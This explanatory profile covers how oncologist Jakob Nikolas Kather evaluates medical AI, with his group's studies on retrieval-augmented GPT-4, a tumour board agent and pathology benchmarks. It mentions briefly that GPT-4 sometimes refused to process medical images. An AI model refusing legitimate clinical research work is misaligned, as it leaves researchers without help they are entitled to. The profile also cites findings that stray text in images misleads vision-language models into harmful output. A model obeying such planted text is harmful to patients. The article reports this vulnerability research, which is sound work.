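# Jakob Nikolas Kather on hype, evaluation and trust in medical AI

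## Who Jakob Nikolas Kather is and where he comments on medical AI

Jakob Nikolas Kather is a German oncologist and professor who builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for cancer care. His research group trains models on microscope images of tumours, radiology scans, genetic data and the text of medical records. He also tests other people's systems and helps write European guidance on how doctors should use such systems. He comments publicly on what medical AI can do, what its test scores show, and what doctors should establish before they use it on patients.

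### Career and roles

Kather came to AI through medicine. At TU Dresden's public discussion *No longer thought* (2023), which the university released as a podcast, he said that he had programmed on the side during his medical training. Medicine is full of images, and he wanted to solve problems with them himself.

One of those problems became a long line of research. Some tumours have a defect called microsatellite instability, which can change the choice of treatment and which doctors normally look for with a separate laboratory test. Oncologists call such a feature a biomarker, meaning something measurable about a patient or tumour that helps to predict the course of disease or the response to treatment. In 2019 Kather and his co-authors showed that a model could predict the defect directly from tissue slides of gastrointestinal tumours. Kather Lab's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence* still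 lists this work among its selected publications. In *Dr. KI statt Dr. med.?*, a lecture to German cancer specialists, Kather (2023) explained that a tumour's genes shape how its tissue looks, so a model can infer the genes from the tissue's appearance. He said in the same lecture that a product of this kind was already available for clinical use in the EU.

In June 2022 Kather moved from the university hospital in Aachen to Dresden University of Technology (TU Dresden), to a new chair of Clinical Artificial Intelligence at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center (EKFZ) for Digital Health. EKFZ for Digital Health's *We welcome Jakob N. Kather as Professor for Clinical Artificial Intelligence* announced that he would also work in one of the Dresden university hospital's medical clinics. It quoted him on the steps his field has to connect, from finding a clinically relevant problem and developing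 the method to clinical testing and a medical product. He became a senior physician in medical oncology at the Dresden hospital, and ESMO's *Jakob Kather* lists appointments in both medicine and computer science.

In October 2026 he moved to Heidelberg, where he already had a hospital affiliation. He remains affiliated with TU Dresden and the Dresden centre, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Prof. Jakob N. Kather*, which gives no title for the Heidelberg post.

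Kather influences policy mainly through the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), which represents more than 45,000 cancer professionals. He is deputy chair of its Real World Data and Digital Health Task Force. According to NCT/UCC's *Safe use of large language models in oncology* (2025), in that role he led the international panel that produced ELCAP, ESMO's 2025 guidance on language models in clinical practice. He is also the last author of EBAI, ESMO's 2025 requirements for AI-based biomarkers. Both documents appeared in Annals of Oncology, where he has been an editor since 2024.

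### Where he comments, and how much each source can bear

Kather speaks mostly to other professionals. He has signed opinion pieces in The Pathologist, a trade magazine, and in the ESMO Daily Reporter, the news outlet of the European Society for Medical Oncology. In August 2024, Kather, Ferber and colleagues published the editorial *Large language models could make natural language again the universal interface* in Nature Medicine. The same year, Kather introduced a German journal issue on AI by telling doctors that the expansion of these methods was only beginning and that now was the time to engage with them. Springer published his textbook on AI for physicians in 2025. Signed pieces like these are the best evidence of his views because he had room to give reasons.

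Talks are harder to use because their slides stay online without the spoken part, and slide headings are blunt. On a 2023 slide, Kather warned that ChatGPT-4 should not be used for clinical decision making. In a heading in *Guidelines for AI in Oncology* (Kather, 2026), he wrote that medical reasoning is "superhuman now" and cited a research paper underneath. He may well have qualified both statements aloud, so neither should carry much weight without the study behind it.

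Kather's statements in press releases are short and tend to be general. In a release on AI in biomedical research, EKFZ for Digital Health quoted him as saying that scientists have a duty to use AI responsibly and to define the conditions for doing so, which few people would dispute. The ELCAP release is more specific. In it, he distinguishes tools that assist a doctor from systems that start actions on their own, and says the second kind will need separate guidance.

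Kather's social media posts contain less argument than their number suggests. On Bluesky, 17 of his 25 entries between March 1 and July 3, 2025 were reposts (Kather, 2025). Two of the remaining eight announced papers, and the rest included a job advert, a photo of the research group and a complaint that a conference reviewer seemed to have used a chatbot. In one of the announcements, he noted that his group had submitted its paper on an AI system for tumour boards (the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment) in August 2024, and that the journal published it in June 2025. After a ten-month delay, readers of such a paper are usually looking at results from models that newer ones have already replaced. LinkedIn allows longer posts. In one that OncoDaily's *Jakob Nikolas Kather* reprinted, he explained a review article in plain words, describing a shift from AI that classifies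 and predicts to AI that runs whole workflows.

The closest thing to an interview for the general public is the 2023 podcast by TU Dresden's medical faculty and the Sächsische Zeitung, a regional newspaper, in which Kather took questions from lay listeners. Asked whether a patient can refuse a diagnosis by AI, he said of course, just as patients refuse X-rays or blood transfusions. He said the doctor, not the manufacturer, is responsible if an AI's treatment suggestion turns out badly. He also said that his dream was for AI to take over the boring, repetitive parts of medicine, and that the path from research to clinic rightly takes years because patients are entitled to safe methods.

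### Declared interests

Kather opens his talks with a list of his financial interests, as is customary at medical congresses. The lists from 2023 and 2026 show how his interests have changed.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | StratifAI | StratifAI, Synagen, Spira Labs |
| Advisory work | Owkin, Panakeia, DoMore Diagnostics, Histofy | Bioptimus |
| Fees | Bayer, BMS, Eisai, Fresenius, MSD, Pfizer, Roche | The same seven, plus AstraZeneca, Daiichi Sankyo and Janssen |

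He holds shares in three companies, all German. Bioptimus, a French company, develops foundation models for biology. Most of the companies that paid him fees make drugs.

These ties matter because Kather both builds AI tools and judges them. His group publishes comparisons of pathology models while he advises a company in that market. The requirements he helps write for AI-based biomarkers may affect what it costs to bring these products into clinics. Drug companies also have a stake, since a biomarker can determine which patients receive a drug. None of this is evidence that money has changed his judgement, and people who develop medical technology often have such ties. Kather has also disclosed his publicly on a slide.

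Optimism about medical AI can serve Kather's business interests, but so can caution, because strict requirements can protect a company that is able to meet them from rivals that are not. His claims, whether hopeful or cautious, therefore deserve more weight when people without a stake have confirmed them.

### The terms he uses

Readers need some technical vocabulary to follow Kather's comments. Most of the terms relate to AI that reads images, AI that reads text, and how researchers test both.

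A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. A pathology foundation model has learned from images of tissue slides, often millions of them. It turns each small piece of a slide into a list of numbers that describes what the tissue looks like, and researchers usually then train a much smaller model to get from those numbers to a diagnosis or a biomarker. Similarly, someone who has spent years looking at leaves without learning any names could quickly learn to tell oaks from beeches after seeing a few labelled examples. Reusing a general model in this way is routine. Kather told his Dresden audience that newcomers to his group typically download a network released by a company such as Google, find instructions for telling dogs from cats, and follow them using X-rays of pneumonia instead, getting their first results after an afternoon.

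A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind ChatGPT, is a foundation model that reads and writes text. If asked to plan a train journey, it can write a plausible itinerary from its training data, but the itinerary may include trains that no longer run. Adding the current timetable to the prompt should improve the answer. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task, so it could look up the timetable, check a calendar and book the seat. Kather's 2026 slides set out the same progression, from a language model alone, to one with added context, to one with tools. In oncology, the tools might be a search of treatment guidelines or a program that measures a tumour on a scan.

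A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Medical licensing exams have served as benchmarks. At the Dresden event, the moderator, a medical student about to sit her finals, pointed out that ChatGPT had passed the American exam. She thought it would be very bold to conclude from this that ChatGPT would make a good doctor.

Many benchmarks of image models report AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose an airport scanner gives each of ten suitcases a suspicion score, and two of them contain a forbidden bottle. Pairing each suitcase that has a bottle with each one that does not gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. If the suitcase with the bottle gets the higher score in 14 of those pairs, the scanner's AUROC is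 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, and staff cannot use it to decide how high a score should be before they open a bag.

External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. A model may perform well at the hospitals it was trained on and worse at others. Pathology models are prone to this because every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently. According to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, researchers found that current foundation models could identify the hospital a slide came from with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, dates the study to June 2026. If one hospital in the training data treats most of the severe cases, a model can score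 well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, which doesn't work at other hospitals.

In *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*, a study from Kather's group, Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues noted that few publications had independently evaluated pathology foundation models on outside patients. As a related remedy, Kather suggested in the podcast that AI should come with a kind of package leaflet, which would tell doctors, for instance, whether its developers had trained it only on men or only on patients in China.

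Good test results in new hospitals show only that a model's answers are right. Clinical evidence is data from real care on whether using a tool is safe and helps patients. Ideally, it comes from prospective trials, which fix their plan first and then follow patients forward in time. In his 2023 lecture, under the heading "clinical evidence for AI", Kather cited a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by radiologists either with AI support or in the usual way.

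Trials of this kind also show what people do with a machine's answer, which benchmarks leave out. People may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a satnav onto a closed road. In *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) complained that most research focuses on technical metrics and the field lacks ways to measure how well people and AI work together in real healthcare.

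Kather thinks AI is already a powerful technology for medicine. But he thinks a good score does not show that a tool has clinical value, and that guidance and trials therefore have to come before doctors use the tool routinely.

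## What he says AI can do, and how far the evidence supports it

Kather's public statements about what AI can do have become bolder since 2022. Some describe how well a model performs a task and others whether doctors should be using it, which explains most of the apparent contradictions between them. In 2024, for example, he said language models were very good at oncology and, four months later, described AI as a field in its infancy.

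### His statements from 2022 to 2026

In the earliest statement, *Your Newest Colleague?*, Kather (2022) argued for "end-to-end" AI, which goes straight from an image of tissue to a prediction that a doctor can act on. To predict whether a drug will work, researchers might train a model to count immune cells in a tumour and then use the count. An end-to-end model instead learns from the images which patterns go with a response, without being trained to count immune cells. Kather wrote that such models usually rediscover features that pathologists already know, but that "in principle" they could be "smarter" than their inventors (the quotation marks around "smarter" are his) because they can also find new features.

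In the same sentence he dropped the "in principle" and wrote that these systems can detect cancer and predict its subtypes better than the human eye. One of the two studies he cited for this compared a model with 112 dermatologists on images of skin cancer, which is weak evidence about pathologists looking at tissue slides. He also warned that the technology could not be used in patient care immediately, because approval takes years.

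ChatGPT appeared later that year, and Kather was wary of it in his 2023 lecture to German cancer specialists. In the lecture's title, he asked whether "Dr AI" will replace the medical doctor. He began his survey of cancer applications with Watson, a computer system that IBM had promoted for advising cancer doctors. He put early news stories about Watson's first uses in healthcare next to a 2021 New York Times article about what had happened to it. The slide has no comment, but the selection looks like a warning about hype. He then showed knowledge questions for GPT-4, followed immediately by his disclaimer about clinical decisions. A few slides later, he showed a blood smear with the heading "GPT fails."

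By May 2024 his tone had changed. In a post that OncoDaily reprinted in *GPT-4 API to answer medical oncology questions based on guidelines* (2024), he wrote that earlier studies had called language models unsuited to oncology, "but our data debunk these claims!" He added that models with access to treatment guidelines were "very good at medical decision-making in oncology", although they could still improve.

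That September, Kather wrote in *Does artificial intelligence have a place in precision oncology?*, an article for ESMO's news outlet, that language models could process large volumes of text with human-level competency. He also described AI as "still in its early infancy", but he was referring to its introduction into clinics, where he saw problems with biased data, missing approvals and a lack of clinical evidence.

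On Bluesky, Kather (2025) mixes big predictions with complaints about AI products. On December 6, 2024, he told medicine and the businesses around it to "brace for massive changes" from language models, since the cost and value of knowledge and reasoning in healthcare were falling fast. Within two months he was joking about Whisper, a transcription program that had made up text for an empty audio file, and about Microsoft's Copilot, which had covered his slides with links to a broken chatbot. In May 2025 he posted an eye-rolling emoji about ChatGPT and questions on breast cancer treatment. A more serious post announced a paper from his group showing how easily someone can manipulate models that read medical images into producing harmful output. Jokes are poor evidence of a considered view, but these show that he uses the tools himself and notices when they fail.

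His strongest statement is the 2026 slide heading "Medical reasoning is superhuman now". He named the studies behind both this heading and the May 2024 post, so readers can check both claims.

### Language models and cancer guidelines

Dyke Ferber, a member of Kather's group, led the study behind the word "debunk". The researchers asked GPT-4 questions about cancer treatment with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. They then compared its answers with the original guideline documents.

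The group explained the method in most detail for a newer system, which Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, built on the same principle. It works as follows:

1. Software extracts the text from the guidelines and cuts it into short passages. The passages overlap, so that a sentence at the edge of one also appears in the next.
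2. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists, and a database stores them all.
3. When a question arrives, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and looks for the closest passages. A question about "bowel cancer that has spread" can therefore find a passage on "metastatic colorectal carcinoma", although the two have hardly a word in common.
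4. The software adds those passages to the question, and the language model writes its answer from them and cites them.

GPT-4 itself stays the same throughout. If a guideline changes, someone replaces the document in the database, and nobody has to retrain the model.

In the 2024 study, retrieval made GPT-4 much more accurate. With retrieval, 184 of its 218 statements (84 percent) were correct, 30 were inaccurate and 4 were wrong. Without it, 93 of 163 (57 percent) were correct, 29 were inaccurate and 41 were wrong. Most of the improvement came from a drop in wrong statements, from a quarter of the total to about 2 percent.

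A much larger test from the same year looks less encouraging. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLMs in Clinical Oncology*, Rydzewski and colleagues tested LLaMA, PaLM 2, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated higher error rates compared to humans*, they asked each model 2,044 multiple-choice questions from American exams for trainee radiation oncologists, three times each. Only one of the five scored above the 50th percentile of human results. The study also found signs of misinformation about cancers that mainly affect women.

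The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. The exam study tested what models had learned in training, whereas Kather's group gave GPT-4 access to a document. Without that access, GPT-4 scored only 57 percent in the group's own study. A radiation oncology exam also covers more than the content of treatment guidelines. Finally, the exam study ranked models against people, while the 84 percent measures agreement with the document supplied to GPT-4.

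"Debunk" was therefore too strong. Kather's data showed that many of the errors came from missing information, and that supplying it removed most of the worst ones. That is a good reason not to write off language models because a chatbot did badly from memory. But the same data could also be cited to support the claim that GPT-4 on its own was unsuited to oncology. "Medical decision-making" is also broader than what the study tested. A doctor who knows what the guideline recommends still has to work out whether it fits a patient with weak kidneys, an ambiguous scan and a strong wish to avoid chemotherapy.

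### The tumour board agent

The agent study in Nature Cancer came closer to decisions of this kind. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues wrote 20 simulated patient cases, mostly on cancers of the digestive system, which combined a written history with material such as scans and tissue images. They gave GPT-4 about 6,800 medical documents and a set of tools, and let it decide which tools to use. For one patient, it outlined the tumour on two scans from different dates, then used a calculator to find that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. For another, it ran a model on a tissue slide to check for a suspected BRAF mutation, then looked up treatment options for that mutation in a cancer database.

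The researchers listed 109 points that good answers to the 20 cases should contain. GPT-4 alone covered 30.3 percent of them, and the agent covered 87.2 percent. In the abstract, the researchers describe this as an improvement in "decision-making accuracy", but it measures completeness. The comparison also somewhat favoured the agent, because GPT-4 without tools could not measure a tumour on a scan or test a slide for a mutation, and so could hardly make the points that depended on doing so. The study is good evidence that tools help, but weaker evidence about how well the model reasons once it has the facts.

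Four experts judged accuracy separately. Of the agent's 245 statements, they rated 91.0 percent correct, 6.5 percent incorrect and 2.4 percent potentially harmful. That is six potentially harmful statements across 20 patients, which is a lot for a tool that a tumour board might consult every week. About three quarters of the agent's citations supported its statements, but 23 percent were irrelevant and a few contradicted them.

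Ferber and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and acknowledged its limits. The agent received only single slices of each scan and answered once, with no follow-up questions from a doctor. GPT-4 occasionally refused to process medical images, so the researchers discarded those runs and started again. They also considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real hospitals under current data protection rules, because using it would send patient data to a company's servers.

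These scores were already dated when they were published, after the ten-month wait that Kather remarked on, and an agent built on a current model would probably do better. But in May 2026 the review *Precision oncology* still counted this as the only study with direct evidence for truly autonomous agents in cancer care. Two months later, *Agentic AI in medicine* noted that researchers still test such systems largely in simulations or on past cases.

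### The "superhuman" slide

Kather's heading echoes the title of the preprint he cited under it, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). In it, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released the full o1 model on December 5, 2024, the day before Kather wrote that medicine should brace for massive changes. His post doesn't mention the release.

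The final version, which *Science* published in April 2026, no longer had the word "superhuman" in its title or abstract. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the model had outperformed physicians in all the experiments. Most of the physicians' results came from earlier studies that had used the same written cases. For the emergency patients, the researchers recruited two experienced doctors.

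| Task | Cases | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a diagnosis in writing (perfect scores) | 20, in 4 stages each | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Choosing the next steps in care (median score) | 5 | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing unpublished cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 74% |
| Emergency patients on arrival (exact or very close diagnosis) | 76 | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| The same patients on admission to a ward | 76 | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% |

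The model also worked on 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3 percent of them and ranked it first in 52 percent. The model might have seen some of these published cases in training, but it did about as well on cases that appeared after its training data ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

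On his slide, Kather quoted a statement about this problem: the cases "have never been publicly released". The statement applies only to the six unpublished cases in the table. On those six, the model's estimated lead over physicians was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range from just below zero to 41. The lead was not statistically significant, and with so few cases, it could be due to chance. Kather therefore illustrated his boldest heading with one of the study's weakest comparisons, when he could have chosen the emergency patients.

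The emergency test is more convincing because it used the records of real patients at a Boston hospital, including their gaps. The model and two doctors each proposed diagnoses from the same text. Two other doctors then rated the proposals without being told which came from the model, and they could almost never tell. The model's advantage was clearest on arrival, when the least information was available, and had shrunk by the time of admission. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), co-author Adam Rodman said his big conclusion was that the model works with messy real-world data.

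The model's second opinions, however, had no effect on anyone's treatment. It also worked from text alone, while a doctor in an emergency room can see how distressed a patient is. Brodeur and colleagues pointed out that emergency doctors often have more pressing decisions to make than the exact diagnosis, such as how urgent a case is and where to send the patient. They called for prospective trials.

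Newer evidence supports Kather's claim more strongly. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors. The test is closer to a consultation than an exam question is, because the system has to ask for information and order tests before it settles on a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, against 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On a set of emergency cases, it scored 80 percent against 47 percent.

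Such figures depend heavily on the conditions under which the physicians worked. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that an earlier version of the system had a success rate more than four times that of doctors working without references. According to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, physicians in the 2026 study got 22 percent of the 304 hard cases right without references, so textbooks and internet searches added 14 percentage points. 박 also relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases this difficult.

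Even so, a lead of 47 points is too large to be explained by a lack of textbooks. AI now diagnoses written and simulated cases better than the generalist physicians who have competed against it, so the slide is right in that sense. But Kather showed it in a talk about oncology, while Brodeur and colleagues concentrated on internal and emergency medicine, and Microsoft tested diagnosis. Cancer specialists usually know the diagnosis already and have to choose a treatment. The closest evidence on choosing treatments is still the agent's 20 simulated patients.

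None of these studies measured whether patients did better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) made this point about the Microsoft simulation. An AI might correctly suggest a rare tumour, but the patient would gain nothing if the doctor dismissed the suggestion. It might also suggest so many other diagnoses that patients have unnecessary biopsies. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that supplied Brodeur's emergency cases.

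### Whether he changed his mind

Kather changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about how capable language models are, and the evidence that emerged through 2026 gave him good reason to. When he showed "GPT fails" in 2023, his group had not yet published its retrieval results and o1 did not exist.

His view of whether AI is ready for doctors to use has changed much less. Kather followed his "superhuman" slide with one on ESMO's ELCAP guidance. He evidently thinks doctors need rules before they rely on a model, even one that reasons better than they do. The review *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* similarly separates technical performance, clinical utility and real-world use. In both 2022 and 2024, Kather wrote that AI has the "potential" to improve outcomes or treatment, but he did not claim that language models had already done so.

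He is least careful when he moves from one of these subjects to another without saying so. In the May 2024 post, he treats a test of guideline questions as a verdict on medical decision-making. In the "massive changes" post, he goes from cheap reasoning to changes in medicine, but cheap reasoning changes medicine only if people use it, and he has said himself that safe tools rightly take years to reach the clinic. Both claims could still be true if doctors and patients turn to ordinary chatbots without waiting for approved products. He may have had this in mind in 2026, when he placed a slide of Guardian screenshots headed "Real World use of AI" directly before the one about superhuman reasoning.

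## Why a high benchmark score does not settle clinical value

In a study in the journal NEJM AI, Jan Clusmann, Kather and colleagues tested the general-purpose models Claude and GPT-4o on microscope images of tissue and found that stray text in an image can mislead a model. "It is not enough to show what a model can do," Kather said in a press release about the study, adding that researchers must also find out what it cannot do yet. The German original, Universitätsmedizin Mainz's *Forschende aus Mainz und Dresden beschreiben mögliche Schwachstelle populärer KI-Modelle*, appeared on May 23, 2025, and the English wording comes from EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models*.

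Most benchmarks measure what a model can do. Kather's group runs such benchmarks, and its comparison of 19 pathology foundation models is a good example of how much a hospital can learn from a score.

### How his group tests pathology models

A scanned tissue slide is too large for a model to process in one piece. Neidlinger and colleagues therefore cut each slide into square tiles about a quarter of a millimetre wide and discarded those showing only background. Each foundation model converted a tile into a list of 384 to 1,536 numbers.

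The researchers then trained a small model on those numbers for each task. To predict microsatellite instability in bowel cancer, for example, they had 429 patients, 61 of whom had the defect. For each patient, the small model received the tiles and one label indicating whether the defect was present. Nobody marked where in the tissue to look, so the model had to learn which tiles mattered. This method, called weakly supervised learning, saves pathologists from outlining tumours by hand on thousands of slides. The researchers trained five versions of each small model on different portions of the data and averaged their scores.

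Neidlinger and colleagues took all their training slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. They tested on another public collection, CPTAC, and on patients from Germany, Switzerland and Italy. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. The group reports that none of the 19 foundation models had been trained on the test slides either. Some had been trained on TCGA, but that gave them no exposure to the test slides. However, several companies keep their training data private, so readers cannot fully verify this for their models.

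### What the comparison found

The study appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering in October 2025. It covered 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, bowel, stomach or breast cancer, in 13 cohorts. Of the 31 tasks, 19 were about biomarkers, 7 about prognosis and 5 about the form of the tissue.

CONCH, which was trained on images paired with captions, had the highest mean AUROC, at 0.711. Virchow2, which was trained on images alone, was just behind at 0.709. In the 29 tasks where the group tested for statistical significance, CONCH beat Virchow2 in five and Virchow2 beat CONCH in six, so it would be fairer to call this a tie. Prov-GigaPath followed with 0.692, and PLIP scored lowest of the main models, with 0.64.

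The models' ranking also depended on the task. Virchow2 did best on bowel cancer, while BiomedCLIP, which ranked in the lower half overall, did best on breast cancer. Prov-GigaPath led on a group of seven features that few patients have. A hospital that wants to predict one biomarker in one cancer therefore learns little from the overall ranking.

A mean AUROC of 0.71 is not high, since the model ranks 29 of every 100 pairs the wrong way round. For prognosis, the best mean was only 0.63. But these averages combine very easy tasks with very hard ones. In the supplement, Neidlinger and colleagues reported that CONCH identified the right subtype for 95 percent of lung cancers, but the right KRAS gene mutation status for only 41 percent of bowel cancers in the German DACHS study.

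The group also averaged the predictions of the four best models, which raised the mean AUROC by 1.2 percent over CONCH and reduced the number of wrong classifications from 6,478 to 6,076, or by 6.2 percent. Nearly all of that reduction came from one task, predicting BRAF mutations in DACHS, where errors fell from 702 to 314. Across the other 30 tasks, the combination made only 14 fewer errors than CONCH, because it did better on some and worse on others.

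Even 314 errors is a lot for this task. Only 151 of the DACHS patients had a BRAF mutation, so declaring every patient free of it would have produced 151 errors, though that rule would be useless because it would never find a mutation. The error count is high partly because the group used the same cut-off of 0.5 for every task. A hospital would have to choose its own cut-off.

Neidlinger and colleagues also concluded that the diversity of training data matters more than the amount. CONCH's results support this, since it did better than BiomedCLIP with less than a tenth as many image-caption pairs. But most of the correlations between training data and performance were not significant. Performance on tasks about tissue form rose about equally with the number of patients and the number of tissue sites in the training data, so the study can't clearly separate diversity from quantity.

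Kather has advised two companies with models in the comparison, Bioptimus and Panakeia. Bioptimus's H-optimus-0 and Panakeia's model tied with UNI for fifth place at 0.68. CONCH was significantly better than H-optimus-0 in seven tasks and significantly worse in none. In the 2024 preprint, Neidlinger and colleagues listed StratifAI, in which Kather holds shares, as an affiliation of Kather and two co-authors. There is no sign in the results that these ties helped any model.

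### The hospital's signature in the image

A model can pick up on features of a slide that have nothing to do with the disease. The Dresden group checked for this with heatmaps, which highlight the areas that contributed most to a prediction. For four models, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted pen marks. These marks appeared on 90 percent of a sample of 50 DACHS slides, but they barely affected the scores because they were equally common in patients with and without the trait being predicted. They could affect scores much more at a hospital where pathologists mark only the tumours they are sending for genetic tests.

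The laboratory traces that let models recognise a slide's hospital are harder to see than pen marks. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Communications in June 2026, introduced a benchmark called PathoROB to measure their influence. PathoROB contains about 100,000 small images of 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, is higher when the numbers a model uses to represent an image reflect biology more than the hospital.

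All 20 models in the study had deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. According to BIFOLD, one of the models, Phikon-v2, grouped images of tumour and normal tissue mainly by hospital. Another, Virchow2, separated the same images into tumour and normal tissue first, and by hospital only within those groups. In one test, a model labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

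Testing on outside patients, as Kather's group did, offers some protection, because a model that relies on such shortcuts should score worse there. The two benchmarks also partly agree. In PathoROB, the most robust models tended to be those trained on images with text and those trained on large, diverse collections, which fits CONCH and Virchow2. But good results in a few outside cohorts don't guarantee good results at the next hospital, where the scanner and mix of patients may differ.

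Researchers have since made progress on the problem. In July, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) described additional training that raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their results on other benchmarks. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported scores approaching 0.9, though the models became slightly worse at grouping tissue of the same type on TCGA images. PathoROB's original scores therefore understate what developers can now achieve. A laboratory would still need to test a model on its own slides, because a high index makes these errors less likely but does not rule them out.

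PathoROB's creators also have a commercial interest. The Berlin company Aignostics helped develop the benchmark and uses it to show that its own model, Atlas 2, is robust.

### Faulty labels

The labels in a benchmark can be wrong. In *HISTAI*, Hewitt, Reitsam and colleagues (2026) checked a public collection of more than 112,000 slides that researchers can use to train and test models. Kather was the last author and helped conceive the study. The team behind the collection also built Hibou, one of the models in the Dresden comparison.

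The HISTAI spreadsheet gives the pathologist's final diagnosis in a column called "Conclusion", but many programmers would take the column called "Diagnosis" for the right answer. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the "Diagnosis" column contains what the referring doctor assumed beforehand. In the 328 cases the team reviewed, the two columns agreed in only 20.7 percent and contradicted each other in 27.1 percent. In the rest, the "Diagnosis" entry was too vague rather than wrong, such as "lung cancer" without the type.

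Using the right column does not solve the whole problem. The pathologists compared the conclusions with the slides for 198 cases and found that 60 (30.3 percent) had no accurate diagnosis. In 52 of the 60, the entry gave genetic findings instead of a diagnosis, listed several diagnoses, or called for further analysis, so a careful researcher would notice and exclude them. The other eight, about 4 percent of the 198, had a diagnosis that did not match the slide, which is harder to catch because nothing in the spreadsheet shows the error. If 4 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a perfect model can score only 96 percent, and a model that has learned to repeat the mistakes could beat it. About half of the 198 cases came from the lung and bowel collections, so the error rate may be different elsewhere.

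Labels can also become outdated. The pathologists found 55 cases of a common group of adult brain tumours, and none met the World Health Organization's current criteria for a diagnosis. Those criteria require genetic information, and only 15 of the cases included the status of the most important gene, IDH.

Even an accurate label may not answer a doctor's question. One task in the Dresden comparison was to tell whether a bowel tumour came from the left or right side of the colon, which the surgeon who removed it already knows. For breast cancer, the group predicted how active the genes for hormone receptors and HER2 were, because it considered gene activity more objective than the antibody stains that pathologists use. But oncologists usually choose treatments based on those stains, and a model could do well on this task even if its predictions sometimes differed from the stain results.

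### The person using the tool

Wekenborg and colleagues argue that medical AI has value only through its interaction with people, and that researchers have studied that interaction mostly in laboratories. Real clinics have time pressure, interruptions and old equipment. In one of the paper's examples, a Google Health study in Thailand, clinics used an algorithm to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The algorithm rejected many photographs for poor quality, although human readers could have assessed them. Staff had more work and stress, and patients waited longer. A benchmark of only good photographs would not have shown these problems.

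Wekenborg and colleagues propose measuring how doctors get on with AI during their normal work. Doctors would wear smartwatches that record signs of stress, such as heart rate, and answer a few short questions on their phones. Cameras could also record their posture and facial expressions, and AI would analyse the data. The researchers had not yet tried this in a hospital.

The proposal's weakness is that most of it concerns how doctors feel. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer from a machine may feel relaxed and confident, so researchers would also need to count errors. Wekenborg and colleagues think that measures such as error rates transfer easily from the laboratory to the clinic, but this seems optimistic because someone would have to establish the right answer for every real patient.

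A broader review partly supports their complaint. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 140 studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and October 2025, so researchers have not ignored the subject. But the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Most reported benefits from the collaboration, especially in interpreting diagnostic tests. A human user can therefore make a tool either more or less valuable than its benchmark score suggests.

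### The same test in two hospitals

The value of a test also depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. In an invented example, a model predicts a biomarker with a sensitivity of 90 percent, so it flags 90 of every 100 patients who have the biomarker. Its specificity is 80 percent, so it clears 80 of every 100 patients who don't. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

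| | Hospital A: 15% have the biomarker | Hospital B: 5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the biomarker | 150 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 135 | 45 |
| Missed | 15 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | 170 | 190 |
| Flagged patients who have the biomarker | 135 of 305 (44%) | 45 of 235 (19%) |

The model is equally good at both hospitals, and its AUROC could be identical. But at hospital B, four out of five flagged patients do not have the biomarker. If doctors there prescribed a drug based on the model's result, most of the patients who got it should not have received it.

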